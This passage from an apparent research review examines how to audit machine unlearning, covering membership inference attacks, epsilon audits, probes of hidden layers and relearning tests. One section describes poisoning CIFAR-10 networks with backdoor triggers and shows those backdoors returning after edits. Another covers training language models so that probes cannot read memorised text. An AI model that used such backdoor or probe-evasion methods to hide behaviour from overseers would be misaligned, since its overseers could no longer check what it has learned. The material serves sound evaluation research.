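Gu, He and Chen (2025) tested SSD image by image in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*. They also tested Fisher forgetting and SalUn, which uses gradients to choose the weights to change and then fine-tunes them. They used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The A-LiRA attack needs only two shadow models for each image, one trained on the image and one trained without it. To get enough values to fit a normal curve for each model, the tester runs 100 flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the image through both. The tester then runs the copies through the model under test, takes the highest value, and calculates which curve it fits better. Testing one CIFAR-10 image took about half an hour on a graphics processor, including extra models for setting the cut-off. Standard LiRA took 4.8 hours and was about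 equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.706 compared with 0.703 for A-LiRA.

Gu and colleagues trained 500 networks on random halves of the data. To measure how exposed each image was, they ran a membership inference attack for it on every network. They then divided the true positive rate (the share of networks trained on the image that the attack correctly identified) by the false positive rate (the share of the other networks that it wrongly flagged). After unlearning chosen images, they measured the ratio again.

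Most of the deleted images became harder to identify, but a small share became easier. Deletion worked better for the images that were most exposed at the start. Gu and colleagues suggest that a method may remove some features shared by similar images, which makes the remaining features more distinctive. They did not test this explanation, and some of the increases in exposure may be noise in the estimates.

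They also audited networks trained with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds noise so that no single example can change the result much. The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value is stricter. Apart from a small allowance, no attack can achieve a ratio above

true positive rate / false positive rate ≤ e^ε

On these networks, all the deleted images became safer, but some retained images went over the limit after unlearning with each of the three methods. This is possible in principle because differential privacy's guarantee carries over only to what is computed from the network alone. SSD also uses the training data to calculate its importances, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the dampened network.

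The evidence for actual violations is less convincing. Gu and colleagues first state the limit correctly, as a limit on the logarithm of the ratio, but later compare the ratio itself with ε. For ε = 2, the ratio may be as high as 7.4, so a cut-off of 2 would count many permitted values as violations. They also report violations for ε = 6, where the limit is about 403, but each image had only about 250 networks that had not trained on it. The smallest false positive rate above zero was therefore 0.4%, and the ratio could not exceed 250 unless there were no false positives.

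A-LiRA is also less suited to unlearning than U-LiRA because neither of its shadow models has unlearned anything. It can show whether a dampened network still treats an image like training data, but if dampening gives the image an unnaturally low score, A-LiRA will probably label it "never seen" and miss the over-forgetting. The audit gives some evidence that SSD doesn't protect all deleted images, but it doesn't measure how far a dampened network is from a retrained one. Luo and colleagues' test with single pairs of colours and shapes addressed that comparison more directly.

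### Scores for partial removal

A yes-or-no guess about membership is a crude measure when a method may have removed only part of an example's influence. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score between 0 and 1 for each example. A score of 1 means the model still responds to the example as it did after training on it, and 0 means it responds as if it had never been trained on it.

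Their method, IAM, needs the original model and as few as one shadow model that never saw the example. It converts each model's probability p for the correct label into a response

r = −log(−log p)

which spreads out probabilities close to 1. (The working version adds small constants so that the response can't become infinite.) IAM then marks out evenly spaced levels between the shadow model's response and the original model's. At each level, it estimates the probability q that the unlearned model's response is higher than a typical response at that level. The score is a weighted average that counts the higher levels more:

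score = (1 × q₁ + 2 × q₂ + 3 × q₃ + …) / (1 + 2 + 3 + …)

If there are two levels, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.4, the score is (0.9 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.57, so a little over half of the example's effect would seem to remain.

Wang and colleagues first checked IAM on networks retrained without 500 random images, where the right answers were known. With one shadow model each, IAM achieved an AUC of 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.67 on CIFAR-10, and LiRA achieved 0.88 and 0.63. Both tests scored lower on CIFAR-10, where the networks generalised better. The networks classified 94% of new images correctly on CIFAR-10, compared with 72% on CIFAR-100, and deleted images look much more like retained ones when generalisation is good. This pattern supports the idea that overfitting explains part of the gap between the U-LiRA results of Hayes and colleagues and those of Naderloui and colleagues.

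IAM's scores for partial removal were tested on networks that had not seen the original training data and were then trained on it, with 20 versions saved along the way. The rank correlation between the scores and the stage of training was 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be a perfect match. The test assumes that half-unlearned networks resemble half-trained ones, which may not be true of a network with a small group of dampened weights.

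IAM scores are easier to use for comparisons than as absolute measures. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on news articles and retrained it without about a third of them. The removed articles should have scored 0 but averaged 0.33, compared with 0.84 for the retained ones. When the researchers instead left the weights unchanged and added an instruction to act as if the articles were unknown, the articles meant to be forgotten averaged 0.90, correctly indicating that the model had been trained on them.

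It can't detect over-forgetting of the deleted data, however. If the unlearned model's response is far below the shadow model's, every q is close to zero and the score indicates complete removal. (Wang and colleagues use the similar term "over-unlearning" for damage to retained examples, which IAM can detect.)

They applied IAM to seven approximate methods, including SSD, Fisher forgetting and neuron masking, and reported risks of incomplete removal and damage to retained examples. The benchmark covers the removal of whole classes, which they describe as simpler than removing random images, so it gives little evidence of how well these methods handle a request from one person.

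Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, use no shadow models. They object that conventional attacks learn to separate training examples from unseen ones, while an unlearned example may resemble neither. A classifier with only these two labels may call it "unseen" even though the model responds to it abnormally. This criticism applies to A-LiRA and many population attacks, but much less to U-LiRA and RULI, whose shadow models have unlearned the example.

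Sun and colleagues support their argument with an upper bound on an attack's error. The bound rises as the unlearned examples become less like the attack's training data. A higher bound doesn't prove that the actual error is larger, so it shows a possible weakness but not how much that weakness matters in practice.

Their own method, SMI, compares the model's internal features for three groups of examples. It treats the features of the deleted group as a mixture:

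deleted = ρ × unseen + (1 − ρ) × retained

The estimated proportion ρ is the forgetting rate. SMI estimates it by matching how the features vary together in each group. In a simplified version that uses only averages, if a feature averages 10 on retained examples, 6 on unseen ones and 7 on deleted ones, then ρ is 0.75, because 7 is three quarters of the way from 10 to 6.

This greatly reduces the computation, but it gives one figure for the whole forget set, so it can't identify whose record the method failed to remove. The mixture is also hard to reconcile with the objection that motivated SMI, because if unlearned examples differ from both other groups, no mixture of the two will describe them correctly. In the simplified version, an average of 2 would be well outside the range from 6 to 10, but since ρ can't exceed 1, SMI would indicate complete forgetting.

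### Are these attackers realistic?

U-LiRA assumes an attacker who knows the developer's training and unlearning methods, has data similar to the training set, and can train many shadow models. Few outsiders could meet all these conditions. Hayes and colleagues accept that the attack may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that privacy has to hold in the worst case. They also point out that papers on approximate unlearning rarely specify which attackers their methods should withstand.

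The population attacks aren't necessarily more realistic either. The strongest one learns its rule from the unlearned model's outputs on examples already labelled "deleted" or "never seen". An outsider wouldn't have those labels, since the attack is meant to infer them. In this respect the weak test gives the attacker more help than U-LiRA does, but it still detects less.

A developer, who has the data, the training program and the unlearning program, can also use U-LiRA or RULI to measure how far a method falls short. RULI's comparison with retrained models is explicitly meant for developers, since an attacker would normally have only the unlearned model.

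The amount of computation required is a more serious objection. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 images with 30 unlearned shadow models per image takes U-LiRA about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model. RULI reduces this to 36 times by using each model for many images. Wang and colleagues object that such tests can require more computation than the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. A developer with enough computation to run them for every request could retrain instead. Shadow-model audits are therefore more useful for choosing a method in advance, on models small enough to train repeatedly, than for confirming a particular deletion.

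A successful audit can still overstate the danger to one person, because it assumes that half of the candidates were in the training data. At a false alarm rate of 1%, RULI detected 11.8% of the strongly memorised images that SCRUB had been used to unlearn. If the candidates are evenly split, about 92% of the images it flags had been in the training data and were then deleted. If only one candidate in 100 was ever in the training data, that share falls to about 11%. Most of the people flagged by an outsider searching a large population would therefore not have been in the data. But someone who already has good reason to suspect that a particular patient's scan was in the data could learn a great deal.

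## Audits that put a number on the failure

U-LiRA and similar attacks measure how often a tester guesses correctly, but certified unlearning methods come with a guarantee expressed as a value of epsilon (ε). To check that guarantee, the tester has to convert correct guesses into a statement about ε. In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues published an auditor that does this and applied it to both certified and approximate methods.

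### What epsilon promises

Let U be the unlearned model and R a model built without the forget set. Both are random, because training and unlearning involve chance. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

P(U is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in S) + δ

and the same holds with U and R swapped. The first parameter, ε, limits how much more likely any outcome can be with one model than with the other. The second, δ (delta), is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break this limit.

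Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two models a tester receives. If δ is zero, no outcome can favour one model over the other by odds of more than e^ε to 1, so the tester cannot be right more often than

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The attacker's maximum accuracy is 50% for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1, 95% for ε = 3 and 99.995% for ε = 10. A guarantee with ε = 10 therefore gives almost no protection in this game.

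Under the definition, the developer can build R with any procedure that uses only the retain set. A program that replaced every weight with a random number would achieve ε = 0. So ε measures how well a method removes data, and a low value doesn't mean the model still works or resembles one retrained in the ordinary way.

A guarantee covers every possible attack, so a single successful attack can refute it. If a tester is right 90% of the time over many games, ε can't be 1. But a better attack may always exist, so an audit can only put a lower bound on ε. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes a Google Research test with a similar limit. It looks for significant evidence that two sets of observations come from different distributions, but finding none does not prove that the distributions match.

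An audit's lower bound on ε can be far below the guaranteed value even in simple cases. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a linear regression problem in which the developer adds noise to the trained weights. The guaranteed ε was 10, but the audit showed only that ε was at least 2.5. On a problem with a single weight and a different method, the audit gave a lower bound of 2.3 when the guaranteed ε was 100.

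### From correct guesses to a lower bound

The auditor sets aside some training data as candidates and divides it into batches. In each run, the auditor picks half of the batches at random, trains a network on them and the retain set, and leaves out the other half. The auditor then uses the unlearning method to remove those batches from the network, and has to work out from the unlearned network which batches were used in training.

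The auditor first does 50 practice runs, knowing which candidate images were removed and which were never seen. These runs give two normal curves for each image, like those in U-LiRA. In separate test runs, the auditor compares the network's outputs with both curves, labels the clearest cases "removed" or "never seen", and abstains on the rest. The auditor also knows the network's starting weights and the order of the training data, which few outsiders would.

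With six batches there are 20 ways to choose three, so a blind guess names the right three 5% of the time. If the method satisfies ε with δ = 0, each unlearned model is within a factor of e^ε of the same reference. Two unlearned models can then differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε), and the chance of naming the right three is at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

For ε = 1 the limit is 28%, so an auditor would have at most about a 3 in a million chance of naming the right three in all ten runs. Ten perfect runs would therefore refute ε = 1. For ε = 2 the limit is 74%, and the chance of ten perfect runs rises to at most about 5%. Sarmasarkar and colleagues work at 95% confidence, so they would report a lower bound of 2.

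With thousands of batches, the auditor gets credit for partly correct answers. The lower bound is then roughly half the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that blind guessing would do as well.

### The July 2026 results

Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a small image network on CIFAR-100 and a character-level language model on Shakespeare's plays. On CIFAR-100 they drew the forget set either at random or from largely different classes than the retain set. The table gives their lower bounds on ε:

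| Method | CIFAR-100, random split | CIFAR-100, split by class | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning with ascent at every second step | 100 | 0 | 13.15 |
| Model clipping (certified) | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

Rewind-to-delete, the other certified method in the CIFAR-100 tests, also had very small bounds.

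Two of the high scores are easy to believe because, with the random split, the networks were still more accurate on the forget set than on new images. After the Hessian-based update, accuracy was 67% on the forget set and 51% on new images. After ascent, it was 59% and 54%.

Low accuracy on the forget set can also hide incomplete unlearning. With the split by class, the network classified only 2.5% of the forget set correctly after ascent, yet the lower bound was 86. Its outputs still helped the auditor tell which images of the forgotten classes the network had trained on.

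The score of 0.17 for ascent on Shakespeare is harder to interpret, and it shows success for only one setting of ascent on one small model. The audit could detect leaks there, since fine-tuning alone scored 16. But the ascent steps used a learning rate of 0.05 on the text and only 0.001 on the images. On CIFAR-100 with the random split, ascent followed by fine-tuning scored almost the same as fine-tuning alone, which suggests that the ascent steps did very little there. The language model had also overfitted much less, with about 56% accuracy on its training text and 53% on new text, so it had less to leak.

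### Why the Hessian method's proof fails

Golatkar and colleagues approximated the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with one number per weight. The method in the audit, by Binchi Zhang and colleagues, keeps more of the matrix. It estimates the inverse Hessian multiplied by a gradient, uses the result to move all the weights in one step, and then adds random noise.

According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the proof that this works assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. With such a loss, the step lands near the lowest point for the retain set, as in Golatkar and colleagues' idealised case. The proof limits the remaining distance, so the developer can add enough noise to mask it.

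A deep network's loss has many valleys, and retraining may end in a different one. The step divides the gradient by the curvature, so it can also move a weight the wrong way or too far. With a gradient of 2, the weight moves 0.5 downhill if the curvature is 4, 0.5 uphill if it is −4, and 200 downhill if it is 0.01. The method adds 0.0005 to every curvature to reduce these problems, but this helps only where the curvature is close to zero. Without a limit on how far the result lies from the retrained weights, nobody can calculate how much noise is enough.

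*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* is explicitly about deep networks, so its authors may not accept this account of their proof. The audit also describes the method inconsistently. Its printed formula subtracts the inverse Hessian times the gradient on the forget set, which would make the network better at the data it should forget. Another passage says the gradient is computed on the retain set, for which the minus sign is correct. If the audit's code follows the printed formula, the score of 142.5 reflects a step in the wrong direction and is little evidence about the method.

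### What the noise costs

More noise brings the Hessian method's score down, but at the expense of the network:

| Standard deviation of the noise on each weight | Lower bound on ε | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 19% |

By the time the audit finds almost nothing, the network has lost well over half of its accuracy.

Certified methods for deep networks avoid the convexity assumption by limiting how far the forget set can have moved the weights. Model clipping, by Koloskova and colleagues (2025), treats all the weights as one long vector and repeats this step:

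new weights = clip(old weights − η × (gradient on the retain set + λ × old weights)) + noise

Clipping shrinks the vector to a fixed maximum length, and λ here sets a small pull towards zero. After enough noisy steps to reach the chosen ε, the method fine-tunes the network on the retain set without noise.

The settings leave little of the original network. For ε = 1, the method clips the weight vector to a maximum length of 0.2 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight. The network has about 270,000 weights, so the noise vector is about 52 long, some 260 times the length of the clipped weights. Even for a target ε of 100,000, the noise is more than twice as long as the clipped weights, and the method repeats the step about 4,000 times. The fine-tuning that follows therefore has to relearn almost everything, which makes the procedure closer to a short retraining than to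 a small correction. It takes 50 passes through the data, compared with 400 for the original training.

Rewind-to-delete, by Mu and Klabjan (2025), takes a copy of the network saved before the end of training, trains it on the retain set, and adds noise once. In the audit, training lasted 40 passes and the method went back five. The required noise grows exponentially with both numbers, so neither can be large. The guarantee also requires computing each gradient over the full dataset instead of small batches, which made training so slow that the original network reached only about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100. A network that has learned so little has little to leak, so its low audit score is weak evidence that the method would protect data in a useful network.

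### How fair is the comparison?

Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe a sharp separation between certified and approximate methods, but part of it comes from the design of the audit. For the approximate methods on CIFAR-100, the auditor had 4,500 candidate batches of one image each and made 3,000 guesses per run. For the certified methods, the auditor had six batches of 750 images each. They chose large batches because, with single images, the noise would keep the auditor from beating chance.

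The number of batches limits how large a bound on ε the audit can show. With six batches and the 100 test runs used for model clipping, an auditor who was right every time could have reported a bound of at most 3.2. With 4,500 batches, the limit is above 1,000. The audit of model clipping therefore could not have refuted a claimed ε of 10, let alone 100,000.

Forget-set ascent allows a more even comparison because Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited it with larger batches. With nine batches of 500 images, it scored between 0 and 1.29, depending on how many guesses the auditor made. The certified methods still do better, but the gap is much smaller than 80 to zero. For model clipping, the amount of noise is better evidence of removal than the audit score, because hardly anything of the original weights can remain after the noise is added.

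The large numbers come from adding up small signals across thousands of images, so they don't describe the risk to one person. The audit combines signals this way because certified unlearning has to hold for any subset of the forget set. A bound of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% correct guesses out of 3,000, and 79.5 to about 66%. The first bound is so high because blind guessing would get 71% right with a probability of about 1 in 10^124. But for a single yes-or-no guess, an ε of about 0.9 already permits 71% accuracy. The auditor could also skip the 1,500 images it was least certain about, so the average person in the forget set would be harder to identify than the 71% suggests.

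The score also changes with the number of guesses. For ascent on CIFAR-100, it was 17 with 100 guesses, 90 with 2,000 and 80 with 3,000. The bounds can therefore rank methods audited in the same way, but ε values from different audit designs are not comparable.

The audit is also limited by its assumption that δ = 0, since the certified methods' guarantees allow a small δ above zero. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extended their formula to cover this, but with 4,500 batches the extended formula becomes useless even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This probably matters little for the Hessian result. A tiny δ can account for a rare failure, but the auditor averaged about 71% over ten runs, so that level of success was typical.

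### What this means for dampening

Sarmasarkar and colleagues did not audit dampening, pruning or editing. Of these methods, their Hessian results are most relevant to SSD, because Fisher importance also roughly measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Both the Hessian method and SSD make large changes based on this local estimate, and the Hessian results show that doing so can leave plenty of evidence of the deleted data in a deep network.

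The Hessian method calculates a direction and moves every weight, whereas SSD shrinks a small number of weights towards zero. SSD also has no proof that could fail, but the definition of ε gives, if anything, a more direct reason for doubt. As Foster and colleagues designed it, SSD adds no noise to hide small differences between networks. An auditor who knows the starting weights and the order of the data could in principle reproduce each possible result exactly and compare. SSD therefore can't offer a finite ε against such an auditor, although this doesn't predict how it would score in a practical audit.

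Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, did give SSD a number, using weaker attacks. They used the same kind of guessing game as Hayes and colleagues, with a forget set and an unseen set of equal size. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "forget set" for images that were in it and for images that were not, and the quality of unlearning is

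quality = 1 − (largest advantage of any attack)

Testing on a single split into forget and unseen sets can mislead. Suppose an attacker answers "forget set" whenever an image is blurred, and 60% of the forget set is blurred but only 40% of the unseen set. The attacker has an advantage of 0.2 even against a retrained network. Tu and colleagues therefore swap the two sets, train again and average the results. The advantage from blur is −0.2 after the swap, so it averages to zero.

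On CIFAR-10 with a random tenth of the data to forget, quality was 0.993 for retraining, 0.888 for SSD, 0.709 for Fisher forgetting and 0.587 for no unlearning. Where guessing would be right half the time, SSD's score means the best attack was right about 56% of the time, compared with 71% for the network with no unlearning. A guarantee with an ε of about 0.2 would allow an attack to be right 56% of the time, so this result rules out only stricter guarantees. All the attacks judged images one at a time, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are not strong enough, since even the network with no unlearning scores 0.587.

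Other results in the same paper are much less favourable to SSD. A conventional membership attack had an AUC of 0.76 on the dampened network and 0.62 on the untouched one, so by this measure dampening made the deleted images easier to identify. Tu and colleagues consider such scores unreliable, but this result is hard to dismiss because the attack's AUC on the retrained network was 0.51, about the same as guessing. On a test with swapped labels, SSD scored 0.17, compared with 0.98 for retraining. The forget set was a tenth of the data, which is so large that SSD's usual threshold of 10 should select no weights. The tested version must therefore have used a lower threshold or benefited from the published program's averaging error. A lower threshold changes more of the network, and the quality score can't distinguish removal from general damage.

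Tu and colleagues also prove a link between their score and ε:

quality ≥ 4(1 − δ) / (e^ε + 1) − 1

With δ = 0, this formula guarantees a quality of at least 0.08 for ε = 1 and nothing for ε above 1.1. They tested the link between ε and quality on networks trained with differential privacy, which satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee without any unlearning. Quality on these networks fell from 0.972 at ε = 50 to 0.932 at ε = 600. This is the expected trend, but the results can't confirm the formula because it guarantees nothing at such large values of ε.

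### The June 2026 audit

A month before the July audit, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also reported in *Auditing Machine Unlearning* that Fisher- and Hessian-based methods fail to remove the requested data, even when they come with a formal certificate. They audited ten methods on six datasets using what they call proof of ignorance, which needs neither a retrained model for comparison nor large numbers of shadow models. They found that methods which deliberately make the model worse on the forget set, such as gradient ascent, also fail and damage the model.

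The two audits agree on Hessian-based methods but not on fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning can be effective, while the July audit found a lower bound of 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set. The July audit combines thousands of weak signals, which may explain the difference. It reached that score with only about 66% correct guesses, and a test for clearer evidence might pass the same network.

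The June finding concerns Fisher- and Hessian-based methods as a group, so it may not apply to SSD, which did much better than Fisher forgetting in Tu and colleagues' main comparison. Gu and colleagues included SSD in their per-image audit, but the ε in that study limits how much a network reveals about its training data. It does not measure how close a dampened network is to one trained without the forget set.

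## Traces in hidden layers and what relearning shows

Most of the tests described so far use only a model's outputs. A model can give the right outputs while its hidden layers still contain information about the deleted data. Someone with the weights can look for this information with a probe, or train the model a little further and see how quickly it relearns the deleted data.

### Reading a layer with a probe

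A probe is a small classifier that the tester fits to one layer of a finished model. The tester runs examples through the model, records the layer's activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and looks for numbers w and b that make

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

positive for the forget set and negative for other data. The model's own weights stay as they are. If the probe also sorts examples that the tester did not use to fit it, the layer contains information that separates the two groups.

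It would be a mistake to demand that a probe find nothing after unlearning. A network that has never seen a cat still detects fur and ears, because these help it recognise dogs, and a probe can use the same features to pick out cats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore train several networks from scratch without the forget set and use them as the reference at each layer:

ProbeGap = |probe score of the unlearned model − average probe score of the retrained models|

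They also report the range of the retrained models' scores. An unlearned model that scores far above that range probably still contains the data in hidden form, and one that scores far below it has lost more than retraining would remove. A range is safer than a single reference because one retrained model reflects only one of several valid training recipes, as *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out.

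Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18 networks that were meant to have forgotten the cats in CIFAR-10. They froze the hidden layers, fitted a new output layer on all the training images, including the cats, and counted how many new cat pictures the network then recognised.

| Network | Cats recognised | Cats recognised with a new output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% |
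| Retrained without cats | 0% | 65.8% |
| Trained further on the other classes | 7.2% | 83.3% |
| SalUn (simplified) | 0% | 87.6% |
| Projection edit | 3.3% | 0% |

The five retrained networks ranged from 64.6% to 67.2%. All three approximate methods worked fairly well by the measure in the first column. By the measure in the second, further training and SalUn left the cat features in place, while the projection edit, a relative of DAMP, removed features that a network would have even if it had never seen a cat.

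In a similar test, small networks had to forget the handwritten digit 3. None of the approximate methods stayed within the range of the retrained networks on every probe. The comparison included L1-sparse training, a simplified DAMP and baselines from several papers, including the original SSD paper.

A small ProbeGap does not prove removal, since another kind of probe might find what this one missed. A large internal change doesn't prove it either. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how far 12 unlearning methods shifted the Fisher importance of language models' weights. Methods that led to similar outputs had changed the models very differently, and the researchers warn that a large shift shows only that the model's structure has changed.

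### A backdoor that comes back

Backdoors make it easier to see whether such a trace matters, because the tester knows which behaviour to look for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues poisoned 450 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using a white square, a faint noise pattern or a slight warp as the trigger. The defender knew only 45 of the poisoned images.

Their edit finds the directions in which the poisoned images' activations differ most from those of clean images, relative to the clean images' natural spread, and projects them out at one layer. The defender chooses between the last hidden layer and a middle one by testing both on spare images. These are the shares of triggered images that received the attacker's label:

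| | White square | Noise pattern | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | 94.6% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| Retrained without the 45 known images | 94.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% |
| Edited | 1.5% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The edit lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 points. Retraining failed because the other 405 poisoned images were still in the data.

Information about the trigger was still present in the activations entering the edited last layer. When the researchers fitted a new output layer to those activations, the attack worked on 94%, 100% and 73% of images, compared with 1.5%, 58% and 2.4% for a clean network. This result was inevitable, because an edit to one layer cannot change what earlier layers compute. A relearning test can answer the more interesting question of whether the network can easily start using that information again.

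Each training step in the test used 120 clean images and eight poisoned ones. After a last-layer edit, a single step brought the attack back to 97%, 100% and 76%, while a clean network stayed at 1% to 2%. However, the last-layer edit had not worked well against the white square in the first place, leaving the attack at 39%. The low rates for the square and the warp come from editing the middle layer, and those networks took longer to relearn:

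| Trigger and edited layer | Before | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Clean network after 1, 5 and 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, middle | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% | 1%, 4%, 20% |
| Noise pattern, last | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1%, 88%, 98% |
| Warp, middle | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% | 2%, 8%, 49% |

These numbers can only be interpreted by comparison with the clean network, which learns the noise pattern almost completely within five steps. A tester who compared the networks only at that point would have had little reason to think the edited network remembered anything. The difference after one step reveals the backdoor.

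Poisoning might also have made the networks quick to learn any trigger. To check, the researchers taught the edited networks a new trigger of the same kind, which worked on only 1% to 6% of images after one step. Their first choice of a second noise pattern was unsuitable because it set off the original backdoor on 99.9% of images.

A network can pass the relearning test and still fail the probe. In the network treated with SalUn, the noise pattern worked on 50% of images after five steps of further training, fewer than for the clean network, and the warp came back no faster than the clean network learned it. But a new output layer fitted to SalUn's features restored the attack's success rate to between 79% and 100%. How quickly a behavior returns depends on which weights the further training changes, and a few steps of ordinary training may not change the ones that would restore it fastest.

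Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not run these backdoor tests on SSD, which had also removed a backdoor when the developer knew 10% of the poisoned data. SSD can shrink weights in every layer, so unlike a one-layer edit, it doesn't necessarily leave the early layers intact.

They also tried the edit on random training images, which are closer to an ordinary deletion request. The directions it found looked like noise. Removing directions calculated from images outside the forget set changed the network's behaviour on that set almost as much as removing these did.

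### Secrets in edited language models

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) ran similar tests on text. They trained very small language models, with about 810,000 weights, to memorise invented secrets such as a five-digit code, and then tried to remove the secrets.

In a model that had memorised nine secrets, MEMIT cut the probability of the secrets from 0.978 to 0.00008. A probe fitted on some of the secrets still recognised the others with an accuracy of 1.000, the same as before the edit. In a comparable model that had never memorised the secrets, probe accuracy was 0.661 at the layer where it was highest. Training the model to imitate this clean model's outputs lowered probe accuracy only to 0.922.

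For the relearning test, Rupa and Andy used a model with one secret and edited different parts of it by further training. They then trained the edited model on the secret itself and counted the steps until the secret's probability passed 0.9. This took one step after an edit to the attention layers' value weights and three after an edit to a feed-forward block.

They conclude that a secret which returns after one step was never removed. That may be right, but the test doesn't establish it, because they give no figure for a model that had never seen the secret, and a tiny model might learn a short string in a few steps anyway. The unedited model took two steps even though it already gave the secret with near certainty, so a difference of one or two steps means little. The probe's perfect score on this model is also uninformative because there was only one secret, so the probe couldn't be tested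 on another. The MEMIT result is better evidence of a remaining trace, but the relearning test did not include MEMIT.

Training the edited model on unrelated text for 50 steps did not bring the secret back, and the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 throughout. This offers some reassurance to a developer who expects users to fine-tune a model only on unrelated documents, although the result comes from a single very small model.

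### Training against the probe

Rupa and Andy also looked for traces of passages that ordinary models had memorised, such as the MIT software licence. They paired each passage with a rewritten version in the same style, fitted a probe on several pairs and tested it on a pair it had not seen. From its accuracy they subtracted that of a similar probe at telling two rewritten versions apart. The difference averaged 35 percentage points across the layers of a Pythia model with 70 million weights, and 30 points for Mistral-7B.

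Part of this advantage does not come from memory. An untrained Pythia model with random weights showed an average advantage of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model on the same passages. By the last layer, however, the advantage had vanished in the random model but was still 24 points in the trained one. The rewritten licences also deny the permissions that the original grants, so the probe may be responding partly to odd content. A larger test with 30 documents from Pythia's training data avoided rewriting and found an advantage of up to 41 points.

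Their remedy, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model so that the probe's current direction w no longer separates the two kinds of text. It minimises

loss on other text + λ × average of [w · (h_memorised − h_rewritten)]²

where each h is the list of activations at a layer after one of the passages. The penalty restricts only one direction per layer and leaves the model free to use the others. Since the model can respond by moving the information elsewhere, the program fits w again every 25 steps.

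On the small Pythia model, this made each token of the memorised passages about 26 times less probable on average and raised perplexity on other text from 191 to 216. Training the model to refuse made the tokens only about three times less probable and raised perplexity to 241. On Mistral-7B, memorised tokens became about 14 times less probable, but tokens in other text also became about half as probable.

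The method did much better at stopping recitation than at removing the trace. At the last layer of the aligned Pythia model, a new probe got every held-out passage wrong. Reversing its answers would make them all correct, so an accuracy of zero does not show that the trace was erased. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of accuracy and one minus accuracy. By that measure, the last layer was still fully readable.

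A second version applied the penalty to activations averaged over the whole passage. A new linear probe then scored only 0.55 to 0.57 in the middle layers, but non-linear probes still reached 0.79 there, and the score at the last layer was still 0.93. These figures are also noisy because there were only seven pairs of passages. With so few, a tester who picks the best of several layers will reach 0.93 about once in 20 tries even with shuffled labels. The relearning results cover the edits but not the aligned models, so it is unclear whether the remedy makes memorised text any harder to bring back.

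### Controls for a relearning test

If further training raises an unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set, the model may be relearning the data from scratch rather than recovering traces of it. To tell which, the tester has to give the same training to a model that never saw the forget set. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) does this for image classifiers. It trains a copy of each unlearned model on the forget set for five passes and compares its accuracy after each pass with that of a model retrained without the forget set.

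Compared with a retrained model, a method can seem to resist relearning on one dataset but not on another. *UNO* (2025) trained image generators for 50 steps on 20 examples of a forgotten class. Every unlearned model then produced the class less often than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more often on photographs of faces.

It is also better to test on a part of the forget set that the further training did not use. If a model outputs a phone number after ten steps of training on that number, it may simply have learned the number from those steps. If ten steps on one person's number bring back another person's, the second number must still have been stored in the model, since neither can be worked out from the other. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) combines both controls by keeping the relearning and test questions separate and by also running the relearning on a model trained only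 on the retain set, with the same number of examples and steps and the same learning rate.

Yang and colleagues tested models on questions left out of the retraining, but did not compare them with a model that never had the knowledge. Llama 3.2 answered 92% of their questions about celebrities before unlearning and none afterwards. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, it answered between 18% and 68% of the remaining questions, depending on which of six existing unlearning methods had been used. Training on 1,000 unrelated instructions raised accuracy to between 14% and 33%. Guessing would apparently get about 33% of these questions right, and a model that has learned to avoid the right answer can return to guessing without recovering any knowledge, so only the higher figures are clear signs of recovery.

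Retraining a model on some deleted topics doesn't always restore the others. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an unlearned model retrained on two of five deleted topics answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three, even after 1,000 steps.

Held-out facts can also test unlearning without further training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes models that looked adequate when compared with a retrained model on the facts used in unlearning. On other facts from the forget set, their loss was 2.82 lower than that of a model that never learned them. If the loss is in natural logarithms, they gave the right answers about 17 times more probability.

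### Measuring what the old and new models share

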